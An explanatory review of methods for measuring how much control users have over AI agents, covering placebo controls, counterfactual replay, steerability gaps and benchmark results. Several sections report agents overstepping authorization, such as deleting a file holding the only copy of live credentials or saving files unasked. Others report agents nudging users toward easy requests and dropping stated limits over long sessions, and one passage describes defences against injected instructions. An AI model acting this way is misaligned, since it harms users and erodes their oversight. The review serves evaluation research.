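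*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an unused control makes people feel more in control. In the study, 762 people browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had a dummy slider that only shuffled them, and others had either no slider or a button that swapped the first two threads. Among people who didn't use the slider, there was little evidence that seeing it made them feel more in control. Using the dummy slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Using the working slider had a similar effect, but both estimates are uncertain and people chose whether to use the sliders.

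In an earlier experiment, *The illusion of control* (2018), a dummy slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.13 points for Hsu and colleagues. The smaller figure fits better with *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, which reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In those experiments, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get an outcome they preferred unless it actually made that outcome more likely.

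An unused control therefore probably inflates ratings less than the spreadsheet study might suggest. A control that people use is more worrying, because the feed experiment found no clear evidence that people felt more in control with a working slider than with one that didn't work.

### Satisfaction and regret

A satisfied user may still feel that they had little control. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them frequent chatbot users, and found mean ratings of 4.22 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.33 for control. The gap between the means is hard to interpret, since the ratings answer different questions and one may be easier to agree with than the other. The correlation of 0.32 is more useful because it shows that differences in felt control account for only about 10% of the variation in satisfaction (0.32² ≈ 0.10), so neither rating can replace the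 other. The correlation may be weak partly because the survey measured control with a single question, which makes the ratings noisy. The sample was also mostly students from technical subjects.

Control can matter to people even when it doesn't improve their results. In *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025), 116 people played a cooking game with an AI partner. They could set the partner's behaviour in some rounds, while in others the settings were fixed or hidden. At the same score, players rated the partner they could control as more effective and more enjoyable to work with than the one with fixed settings, and most chose it for their final round. The advantage was larger when they thought the partner had followed its settings. Players seem to have cared whether the control worked, although the survey had no question about how much control they felt.

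When an agent acts in the world, people may also object to something it did well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 students delegate five tasks to OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. They use "delegation regret" for cases where users are unhappy because the agent went beyond what they would have authorized, rather than because it made an error. Their main example is the task of emailing a professor. On a five-point scale of how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, students averaged 4.65 for this task and 2.40 to 2.85 for the others. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without checking with them.

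But the task was to draft *and send* the email, and one student acknowledged having told the agent to do so. The researchers didn't ask about regret directly. They inferred it from students' comments on what was most confusing or risky. The email also got the lowest success rating of the five tasks, at 3.70, so its quality may have contributed to the regret. The results are better evidence that people want a final check before a message goes out than that the agent overstepped. The agent overstepped more clearly when students asked for a schedule. Eight of the 20 were surprised that it had also saved a file.

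### When a rating is worth having

Only the user knows what they were aiming for, and the aim may change along the way. When people in the spreadsheet study worked without plan mode, they stated 35% of their new requirements after seeing the agent's edits. A researcher who compared the result with the first instruction would have missed these. People's sense of control may also be worth protecting for its own sake. Yang and colleagues cite research that links a greater sense of control to better health and well-being in older adults.

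The argument against relying on ratings is that people can only rate what they notice. Suppose users of the travel agent say after each booking whether they got the trip they asked for. They again miss half of version 2's substitutions but none of version 1's slips. They report success 70% of the time with version 1, which is correct, and 75% with version 2, because they count the substitutions they miss as successes. Measured this way, felt control rises by five points from version 1 to version 2, while the chance of getting the requested trip falls by 20 points.

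More questions of the same kind would not fix this. Researchers need to know how ratings respond when control really changes, which they can find out by including a control that does nothing:

1. Before the agent starts, ask each participant to write down the result they want, and let them record any change of mind as they go.
2. Assign participants at random to an agent with a working control, one with an identical dummy control, or one with neither.
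3. Afterwards, ask about control over this particular job, including whether a different request would have led to a different result and whether they could have corrected or stopped the agent. Ask about satisfaction separately.
4. Have someone who doesn't know which agent the participant used compare the outcome with the written aim.
5. Compare the groups as assigned, whether or not people used the control, since those who choose to use it may differ from those who don't.

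The design involves deception, so it belongs in tasks where a wrong result does no harm, and researchers should tell participants about the dummy afterwards. It gives two numbers:

placebo effect = mean rating with the dummy − mean rating with no control

response to real control = mean rating with the working control − mean rating with the dummy

Suppose researchers add a box for confirming the destination to version 2 of the travel agent. They test a working box, which makes the agent book the requested trip every time, and a dummy box, which changes nothing. Users report getting the right trip 75% of the time with no box, 80% with the dummy and 100% with the working box. The placebo effect is the 5-point rise from no box to the dummy, and the response to real control is the 20-point rise from the dummy to the working box. But the working box raised the true rate from 50% to 100%, so users'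 reports reflect only 20 of the 50 points of control they gained.

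## Changing the instruction and comparing the outcomes

A researcher can measure counterfactual influence directly by giving the same agent a different instruction and checking whether the outcome changes, instead of asking people how much control they have. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes controllability in the same causal terms: if a person can control a system, their instructions have some effect on its actions.

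### The experiment

1. *Choose the outcome variable.* For the travel agent, this could be the trip it has booked by the time it stops.
2. *Write alternative instructions* that the user could realistically have given. Change the aim and as little else as possible.
3. *Restore the same starting state* before each run, including files, accounts, prices, the date and anything the agent remembers about the user.
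4. *Run each instruction several times* in a sandbox, where the agent can't spend real money. If the agent asks questions, a stand-in for the user answers in line with that run's instruction.
5. *Repeat the original instruction*, both word for word and in paraphrase, to see how much the outcome varies when the request stays the same.
6. *Compare the distributions of outcomes* between instructions.

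The choice of outcome variable can decide the result. If the researcher records only whether the agent booked something, an agent that ignores the requested destination looks the same as one that follows it. If the record includes the booking reference, every run looks different, even when the request is the same. Descriptions of actions can also be too literal. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another, so comparing option numbers would miss the change from caution to courage.

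Restoring the starting state is often hard. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) points out that a text log can't recover hidden state, irreversible operations or external services that have since changed. Even after a perfect restoration, the agent's own randomness remains. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model's scores on the same task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 over three runs, although the software started in an identical state each time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that models running on a provider's servers vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

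A single run per instruction therefore shows very little. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement in a benchmark score, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Those scores average over many tasks, which already removes much of the noise. For a single task that either succeeds or fails, a researcher needs roughly 90 runs of each instruction to have an 80% chance of telling a 70% success rate from a 50% one. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 runs of one task for each pairing it compared.

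### Total variation distance

Total variation distance is a simple way to compare two distributions of outcomes:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Here P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of outcome y under two different instructions. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. With version 1 of the travel agent, the distance between asking for A and asking for B is

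½ (|0.7 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.7| + 0 + 0) = 0.6

The table gives the distance for every pair of requests. It also includes a third agent, which always books the trip listed after the one the user asks for: B for A, C for B, D for C, and, returning to the top of the list, A for D.

| Pair of requests | Version 1 | Version 2 | Next-trip agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
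| A and D | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| B and D | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| C and D | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average distance** | **0.6** | **0.5** | **1** |
| **Requests met** | **70%** | **50%** | **0%** |

The next-trip agent has the highest possible score but never books the trip the user asks for, so a user can influence the outcome without steering it. A user could get trip A by asking for D, but only after working out the agent's rule.

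Averaging also hides large differences between pairs of instructions. The user's average influence is slightly lower with version 2 than with version 1, but the largest distance for any pair is higher, at 1 instead of 0.6. With version 2, a user has complete influence over the outcome when choosing between A and B but none when choosing between C and D. Researchers should publish the distance for each pair, because the average depends on which alternative instructions they happened to write.

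### The noise floor

Two sets of runs will usually differ somewhat by chance. Suppose a researcher asks version 1 for trip A ten times, then ten times more. The true distance is 0, but the measured distance between the two sets will be about 0.23 on average. With 100 runs in each set, it will be about 0.08. This chance distance is the noise floor, and a measured distance near it is not evidence of influence.

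Subtracting the floor from the measured distance gives too low an estimate, because chance inflates small distances more than large ones. With ten requests for A and ten for B, a true distance of 0.6 will give an average measured distance of about 0.70, and subtracting the floor of 0.23 leaves only 0.47. A better approach is to shuffle the runs between the two instructions many times and count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the measured one. If that rarely happens, chance is an unlikely explanation.

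Paraphrasing an instruction shows how sensitive the agent is to wording, which repeating it word for word can't do. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a language model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. But it also changed 14.1% of its answers when they only paraphrased a sentence, and the difference between the two rates could easily be chance. When they applied this paraphrase baseline to an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect treatment advice, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. A clear gender bias did remain in a task where models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

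If rewording a request for trip A changes the booking as much as asking for trip B does, the user has little usable influence, because their words affect the outcome in a way they can't control.

The same study supports comparing distributions instead of counting changed answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the model's most likely answer stays the same, so counting changed answers would miss the shift.

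### What would have happened in one session

The experiment gives an average over sessions, which may not be enough to answer a user's question about a particular session. For example, a user who asked version 1 for trip A and got C might want to know whether they would have got B if they had asked for B.

Suppose version 1 follows the request in 60% of sessions, and in the other 40% loses track of it and picks one of the four trips at random. The requested trip then has a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × ¼ = 0.7, and each of the others has a probability of 0.1, as in the table. A user who asked for A and got C must have been in a session where the agent lost track, so they would also have got C if they had asked for B.

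Suppose instead that what the agent does with one request is independent of what it would have done with another. The chance of getting B is then 70%, whatever happened with A. No number of repeated runs could distinguish these two agents, because they produce the same table.

The total variation distance does set a minimum. Regardless of how version 1 works, asking for A and asking for B would have led to different bookings in at least 60% of sessions. The figure is exactly 60% for the agent that loses track, and 1 − (0.07 + 0.07 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 84% for the agent whose responses are independent.

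Researchers disagree about which assumption suits language models, which choose each word or part of a word partly at random. Some change the prompt and keep the same random numbers to reconstruct what a model would have written. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that this treats a random process as a deterministic one and favours answers that resemble the original. Beckers argues that running the model again with the new prompt is enough to get the counterfactual answer, because the original answer carries no information about it.

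This dispute hardly matters for measuring control over many sessions, because counterfactuals for individual runs should average out to the result of the experiment. Pona and colleagues prove this for their own method. The dispute matters more when a user complains about one booking, but even then it concerns only the model's randomness. If trip C was the only one with seats left that day, it would still have been the only one if the user had asked for B.

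### Reconstructing a run with a different request

Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, hold both the model's randomness and the conditions in the environment fixed. They describe a run with a structural causal model, in which each variable depends on its causes and on a noise term:

- The agent's actions A depend on the prompt X and noise U_A.
- The environment's response Z depends on A and noise U_Z.
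- The agent's report Y depends on X, A, Z and noise U_Y.

To estimate the report that the user would have received after a different prompt X′, the method works as follows:

1. Keep U_A and U_Y, which the system knows because it generated them during the original run.
2. Infer U_Z from the original actions and the environment's response. This step, known as abduction, uses a neural network trained on simulated runs.
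3. Generate new actions from X′ with the same U_A.
4. Run a simulator of the environment with the new actions and the inferred U_Z.
5. Generate a new report with the same U_Y.

The main test involved an agent that configures a 5G base station. It used 300 pairs of requests that differed in details such as the number of connected devices or the traffic load. Over 100 test cases, the method's mean error for network throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the new request on the real system. A GPT-4 judge compared both reports with the true one and preferred the method's in 92 cases and the re-run's in the other 8. Re-running did worse because the random conditions changed each time.

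The comparison favours the method, however, because the method holds conditions fixed and the true answers were produced the same way. The "real" system was an emulator, and the true answers came from running it again with the same random seed. Outside the laboratory, the method also needs a good simulator and access to the model's random numbers, which users of most commercial models don't have. The conference summary of *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* also mentions a test on drone navigation, so the approach isn't specific to phone networks.

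A single reconstruction may be wrong, so the method can also produce a set of candidates. It draws several possible values of U_Z and generates a report from each. It keeps a report if its quality score is high enough and it isn't too similar to those already in the set, and it stops once the best score passes a threshold. The researchers chose the thresholds using 150 cases with known answers, to satisfy

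P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

R is the chance that a set contains no adequate report, ε is the highest value of R the user will tolerate, and δ is the risk that the calibration fails to keep R below ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the user can be 95% confident that at least 90% of such sets contain an adequate report. In tests on the other 150 cases, the share of sets with no adequate report closely followed the chosen ε.

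The guarantee holds on average over cases like those used for calibration, so it doesn't cover any particular session. It also applies to the agent's report, but measuring control requires knowing the state the agent leaves behind. For the user who asked for A and got C, a useful set of outcomes might contain both B and C, which would show them that the record isn't enough to determine what would have happened if they had asked for B.

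### Testing a correction against a placebo

Users also steer an agent by correcting it partway through. Rerunning the whole task with the correction included is a poor test of the correction, because the new run may succeed by chance. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) finds that how an agent fails depends on what happened during the run as well as on the task, and recommends preserving everything before the correction.

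Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this and add a placebo. They restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with a corrected one, and let the agent continue by itself. Then they do the same with the agent's original action:

effect of correction = success rate after the correction − success rate after the original action

They continue the run five times for each. The placebo removes successes that the agent would have achieved anyway on another try.

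Thirteen models proposed corrections to 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop. Replaying the original action at randomly chosen steps led to success 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo, a worthless correction at those steps would have seemed to rescue more than a quarter of the runs. In one failed run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email, which several models rewrote. The agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with once in five with the original email, an effect of +80 percentage points. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent never succeeded after that change but succeeded three times out of five with the original amount, an effect of −60 points.

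Measuring the effect of a real user's correction would require a different placebo. The corrections in the benchmark were single actions, and the agent received no message explaining them. A user would normally write a message, and any interruption might prompt the agent to check its work. The placebo should therefore be a message with no new information, such as "please continue".

Hindsight can also exaggerate a correction's effect. The models had access to each run in full, including the fact that it had failed. When four of them also reviewed the same runs live, without access to the outcome, the average effect of GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections fell from 45.2 points to 30.6. The other three models showed no significant difference, so this may not be a general pattern, but a researcher should still test corrections that a user could have made at the time.

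Replay can also show when the outcome became settled. Shah makes the agent decide again at each step and checks whether the result changes. Redoing an early decision also redoes every later one, so even an irrelevant early step can seem important. The solution is to find the latest step where deciding again still makes a detectable difference. After that, the agent is unlikely to change course by itself, so a user who wants a different outcome has to intervene. Shah has validated the method only on artificial models with known answers.

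### Hiding the user's request

A researcher can also remove the user's request and see which actions remain. *MELON* (2025) does this to defend agents against instructions that attackers hide in emails and web pages. It replaces the request with a neutral task, keeps what the agent has read, and runs the agent again. If the agent still tries to make the same tool call, such as sending a file, the call was probably prompted by something the agent read and not by the user. The same method could measure the share of an agent's consequential actions that remain without the user's request. A larger share would suggest that the user has less control.

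*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varies the user's request and the retrieved material separately, starting from the same saved state. If an agent would still send an email after the request changes, but not after the researcher removes a suspicious passage from a document, the email depends on the document. In tests on three models, no attack succeeded, and false alarms affected about 2% to 5% of harmless cases. These results show that the two influences can be separated, although attacks are a relatively easy case because the user never wants the hidden instruction followed.

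An action the agent would take even without the request can still be exactly what the user wanted. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests the influence of information by removing it, and counts information as non-influential if it only supports an answer the model would have given anyway. Similarly, an instruction can be redundant because it asks for something the agent would have done anyway.

### An agent that already knows the aim

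Suppose the travel agent can read its user's calendar, sees a wedding at trip A's destination and books A before the user asks. The agent books A with or without the instruction, so the measured influence is 0, even though the user gets the right trip with no effort.

To test whether such an agent is under control, a researcher has to vary the aim as well. Nobody can simply reset what a person wants, but participants can play travellers with assigned aims and matching calendars. Some of the instructions should also contradict the calendar. The table shows two agents that both read calendars, one that defers to instructions and one that overrides them:

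| Calendar suggests | Instruction | Deferring agent books | Overriding agent books |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | A | A |
| B | None | B | B |
| A | A | A | A |
| A | B | B | A |

Only the last row distinguishes the deferring agent from the overriding one. With the calendar fixed at A, changing the instruction from A to B gives a distance of 1 for the deferring agent and 0 for the overriding agent. With no instruction, changing the calendar gives a distance of 1 for both. Ordinary session records probably contain few cases where the instruction contradicts the calendar, so the researcher has to create them.

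An agent that doesn't follow a contradictory instruction may still be under the user's control. The user may have typed the wrong destination, for example, and asking about it may be the best response. The researcher should therefore record a question as a separate outcome and then check whether the agent follows the answer.

### An agent that shapes the request

The agent may influence what the user asks for. For example, a version 3 of the travel agent could always book the trip the user requests, but first show them a glowing description of trip A. Users who wanted A or B would still ask for the trip they wanted, but those who wanted C or D would change their minds and ask for A.

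The user's influence is perfect when measured from request to booking. The distance between any two requests is 1, and the agent meets 100% of them. When influence is measured from the user's original aim, the results match version 2's table, with an average distance of 0.5 and half the users getting the trip they first wanted. An experiment that starts with the request overstates the user's control because the agent has already influenced what the user asks for.

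Causal influence diagrams show when an agent might have a reason to do this. Such a diagram has arrows from causes to effects, and it marks the agent's decision and the utility that the agent tries to maximise. In Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, the example is an algorithm that selects social media posts to maximise clicks. One path in the diagram is

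posts shown → user's opinions → clicks

They say an agent has a "control incentive" on a variable if its influence on that variable affects the utility it achieves. For example, an algorithm that chooses posts to maximize expected clicks has a control incentive on the user's opinions if expected clicks would change when the posts stayed the same but the user had the opinions that some other selection of posts would have produced. This must hold for every optimal way of choosing posts. The researchers prove that a diagram allows a control incentive exactly when a path runs from the decision through the variable to the utility.

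Version 3 has a similar path:

description shown → request → booking → reward

If developers reward an agent for meeting requests, the agent may gain by encouraging users to make requests that are easy to meet. The diagram shows only that this incentive is possible, since its strength depends on the probabilities and rewards involved.

Carey and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions brings no benefit. But the algorithm may still change them as a side effect, for instance if the posts that people already like to click on are also persuasive. Carey and colleagues also warn that if another variable acts as a proxy, an algorithm with no incentive to change people's opinions could still behave just as if it were trying to.

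Carey's thesis uses the narrower term "instrumental control incentive" when influencing a variable helps the agent reach its goal, and "impact incentive" when optimal behaviour changes the variable for any reason, including as a side effect. Penalising the agent for moving the user's opinions away from a baseline is one possible remedy, but it gives the agent a new reason to manage those opinions, because the agent now benefits from keeping them near the baseline.

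For measuring control, the side effects matter as much as the incentives, and an experiment can detect both. A researcher can randomly assign users to see either version 3's description or a neutral list of trips, then compare what they ask for. With the neutral list, a quarter of users ask for each trip. With the description, 75% ask for A and 25% for B. The distance between these distributions is

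½ (|0.75 − 0.25| + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5

This comparison would miss a description that persuaded everyone who wanted C to ask for D and vice versa, because the overall shares would stay the same. Recording each person's aim before they meet the agent would reveal the swap, but not whether the agent had manipulated them or given them a good reason to change their minds, such as a storm forecast for trip C. To find that out, the researcher would also have to check what the agent told them.

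## Testing whether people get the outcome they aim for

In a goal-reaching test, a researcher gives people a goal, lets them use the system to pursue it, and measures how close the outcome comes to that goal. These tests detect agents that respond to every change in a request but never deliver what the user asked for, such as one that always books the trip listed after the one requested.

### What a system can produce and what people can get from it

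People may miss a goal because the system can't produce it, or because they can't get the system to produce it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these two shortfalls:

r(ideal) − r(obtained) = [r(ideal) − r(best available)] + [r(best available) − r(obtained)]

Here r is how much the user values an outcome. The ideal is the best outcome imaginable, and the best available is the best one the system can produce. The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose a user values the perfect picture at 10, the best picture an image model can make at 9, and the picture they end up with at 5. The producibility gap is then 1 and the steerability gap is 4.

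Researchers rarely know what a user values or what the best available output is. Vafa and colleagues get around both problems by taking the goal from the system itself:

1. Have the system produce an output from a randomly chosen prompt.
2. Show a person the output and ask them to get the same system to reproduce it.
3. Let them revise their request a fixed number of times.
4. Ask other people how close each result is to the goal.

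Since the system has already produced the goal, the producibility gap is zero, and any remaining distance is the steerability gap.

In one study, 277 participants used ten image models to try to recreate 554 goal images, with five attempts at each. Separate raters said they would be unsatisfied with 60% of the attempts if they had wanted the goal image, and very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For 54% of first attempts, raters thought the participant's prompt described the goal better than it described the image the model made. Many failures therefore seem to come from how the models interpret descriptions, not only from poor descriptions.

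In a smaller test of five language models, 62 people tried to reproduce 118 rewritten news headlines. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and last attempts were not reliably better than first ones. Participants could not use words from the goal headline unless the original headline also contained them. This rule stopped them from dictating the answer, which real users can do, so the test probably understates how much control real users have.

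The image models date from 2022 to 2024 and the language models from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current models. *GenCtrl* (2026) extends the theory with a way to estimate which outputs a user can reach through dialogue and how certain the estimate is. Robot-control models can also be highly capable but hard to steer. In *ReSteer* (2026), three models that succeeded at over 90% of single tasks scored only 0.25 to 0.40 for steerability when the instruction changed partway through.

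A steerability gap can be small because a system has a narrow range of outputs. A system that could produce only one output would have no gap, because everyone would reproduce it. Vafa and colleagues demonstrated a milder version of this effect by limiting the random starting points available to one image model. People then found its images easier to reproduce, but the model could no longer come as close to images from other systems. Researchers therefore need to report how close a model can come to the intended outcome as well as its steerability gap.

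### Luck, practice and the number of tries

The best of several attempts will usually beat the first even if the person has learned nothing. Vafa and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement came from having more attempts. They gave a language model each participant's first prompt, without the goal or the resulting image, and asked it to write variations. They compared the best image from these variations with the participant's best image. The model achieved 52% of the participant's improvement when it rewrote the prompt as many times as the participant did, and 87% when it rewrote the prompt 20 times.

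Some of that 52% may come from the language model making vague prompts clearer, rather than from luck. Either way, counting all improvement over several attempts as steering overstates how much people influence the outcome. An agent test could use the same control by blindly rewriting the user's first request, running each version from the same starting state, and subtracting the resulting improvement.

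In an earlier paper, *ArtWhisperer*, Vodrahalli and Zou (2023) define steerability as the expected number of attempts someone needs to get an adequate result. They recorded 51,026 attempts in an online game in which players tried to match a target image and received a score out of 100. To estimate the expected number of attempts, they divided the scores into five bands, calculated how often players moved between each pair of bands, and simulated players until they reached the top band. A single revision improved the score only 48.6% of the time.

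Version 1 of the travel agent books the requested trip 70% of the time, so a user needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4 attempts. With version 2, a user who wants A or B needs one attempt, and a user who wants C or D will never succeed. The failures have to stay in the data, because averaging only over users who eventually succeeded would give version 2 a perfect score of 1.

Repeated failures also matter more with agents. A user can discard four bad pictures, but may have to pay for four wrong bookings made by an agent. An agent test should therefore assess everything that remains at the end, including the results of failed attempts.

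People also need time to learn a new system. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce target images with either DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. People got closer with DALL-E 3, but when the researchers ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, the results showed only 51% of that improvement. The rest came from people changing how they wrote prompts. Replaying old instructions on a new version of an agent could therefore understate the control users would have after some practice.

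In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, which removed 58% of the improvement. The blind rewrites in the other study seemed to help because the researchers kept the best of several. In this study, every prompt was rewritten without the participants' knowledge, so they couldn't correct for it. The target images were photographs and designs from outside the models, so the scores mix the producibility and steerability gaps. The comparison still shows that a hidden step between the user and the model can remove much of the benefit of a better model.

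### Missing the target and changing other things

A user who asks for one change may get too little of it, too much of it, or something else as well. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure these errors separately. They treat a text as a point in a "goal-space" whose dimensions are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each scaled from 0 to 1. A rewriting request asks the model to move the text from its starting point z₀ to a goal z*, and the rewritten text ends up at ẑ:

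steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = error at right angles to that direction ÷ ‖ẑ − z₀‖

The double bars mean straight-line distance. Orthogonality measures side effects. It is 0 if the text moves only in the requested direction and 1 if it moves only at right angles to it.

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.2 and a formality of 0.4. The user wants the difficulty raised to 0.7 and the formality left alone, but the model returns a text at (0.6, 0.7):

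- The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.
- The request was for a move of 0.5, and the text fell 0.1 short, so miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2.
- The text moved √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 in total, of which 0.3 was sideways, so orthogonality is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

The user got most of the extra difficulty they wanted, along with a lot of formality they didn't ask for.

Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2,048 rewriting tasks. When users asked for harder texts without mentioning formality, Llama 3.3 70B also tended to make them more formal. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, and no other model they tested did better on a single try. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but had almost as many side effects. Telling a model to change nothing else didn't solve the problem.

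The models could often write better texts than an ordinary request normally produced. The best of four rewrites from a small Llama model had a median steering error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single rewrite from the much stronger GPT-4.1.

They also trained the small model to reduce its steering error in a simpler test with two dimensions. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. Before training, the model had returned 13.2% of the texts unchanged, which avoids side effects but gives the user none of the requested change. Researchers should therefore always report side effects together with how much of the requested change the user got.

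### Actions outside the request

An agent's side effects are harder to put on a common scale, because there is no obvious way to compare a deleted password file with a stray log file. Agent benchmarks usually count unauthorized actions instead, as AuthorizationBench does.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call an action overeager if the user didn't authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it changes something or reads information marked as sensitive. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, and one is an old settings file with the only copy of a live system's credentials. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted the credentials. Those three would still have passed a test of task completion, because the junk was gone.

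For each run, the researchers record the agent's commands and internal tool calls, and compare the files before and after. They then apply fixed rules to decide whether the agent overstepped. In a manual check of 50 runs, the rules had missed no cases of overstepping, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms. These all came from one type of scenario with a faulty rule.

In their most useful experiment, which examined the test itself, they ran 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except for a short passage stating what the user had authorized. Claude Code running the GLM-4.6 model overstepped in 0.0% of scenarios with the passage and 17.1% without it. Without the passage, the rate also rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

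A benchmark that includes the declaration tests whether an agent obeys stated limits. Testing whether it can infer unstated limits requires leaving the declaration out. Success with the declaration is therefore weak evidence that an agent will stay within the limits of users who never thought to mention the credentials. The result is still encouraging for users who do state limits, because a few words greatly reduced overstepping with all three models.

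If researchers leave out the declaration, they also have to decide what the user would have allowed. That decision is easy for the only copy of some credentials, but harder for a settings file that the agent might reasonably need to edit. In a study with real users, researchers could ask participants beforehand which changes they would accept.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 76 scenarios were hand-picked. When the researchers also varied other features at random, such as prompt style and the number of distracting files, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. A second set of MiniMax runs without the declaration gave a rate of 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

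In the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, the software around the model had more effect than the model on how often the agent overstepped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. The benchmark disabled the products' permission checks, so users who keep them on may have more chances to prevent such actions.

A follow-up, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the ranking of the products. It ran 10,000 harmless tasks on 20 combinations of agent software and model. The agents overstepped in 19.51% of runs overall, and the lowest rate for any combination was 4.80%. The choice of software again accounted for more of the variation (56%) than the choice of model (21%), but the highest rate, 57.20%, came from OpenHands running the GLM-5 model. *SNARE* used different models and scenarios, and counted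 any unrequested addition or deletion of files, which may explain the reversal.

*SNARE* learns which kinds of scenario cause trouble for each agent and runs more of them, and it adds small pressures to the prompts and files, so the 19.51% does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. This method is good for finding failures but poor for comparing two versions of an agent, because the search adapts to each version and could give one of them a harder mix of tasks.

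### Limits that fade during a session

People often state a limit at the start of a session and expect it to last. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether models keep following such limits, using 12 models in simulated sessions of debugging a web application. At turn 2, the model read a file containing three requirements, such as giving an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At a chosen turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report, and software checked the report against these rules.

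With Mistral Large 3, compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while every report included the incident number. A company that monitored only the incident numbers would have missed this decline.

The evidence is thin for Gamage's general conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. Results for individual rules cover only four models, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, showed almost no decay. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, but its compliance with the other three prohibitions was still at least 87% at turn 25. Models did not always follow requirements either. Qwen 3.5 added a required closing tag to at most 47% of its reports at every depth.

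The difference could also arise because each time a model includes the incident number, it leaves an example in the conversation for later replies to copy, while leaving out bullet points creates no such example. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish this from the model attending less to the rules as the conversation grows. All eight rules also concern formatting, and nobody knows whether models would stop following a rule against revealing passwords at the same rate.

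Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested limits on what agents do, such as having to ask for approval before deleting emails. The user states the limit, the conversation moves on to other things, and the user later asks the agent to resume the task. The researchers varied whether the conversation in between was short or long, and whether the user repeated the limit when asking the agent to resume.

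GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the limit in 1.0% of runs in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, with a long conversation and no reminder, it did so in 12.4% of runs. All seven models broke limits more often after a long conversation if the user didn't repeat the limits. The long conversations contained about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is short for an agent session.

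This is stronger evidence that users can lose control during a session, because the agents used tools in a simulated environment and the matched conditions isolate the effect of the reminder. It doesn't confirm that prohibitions fade faster than requirements, because the researchers didn't compare the two, and a rule like "ask before deleting" contains both.

The matched runs also give a simple measure of the control lost:

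loss during the session = violation rate without a reminder − violation rate with one

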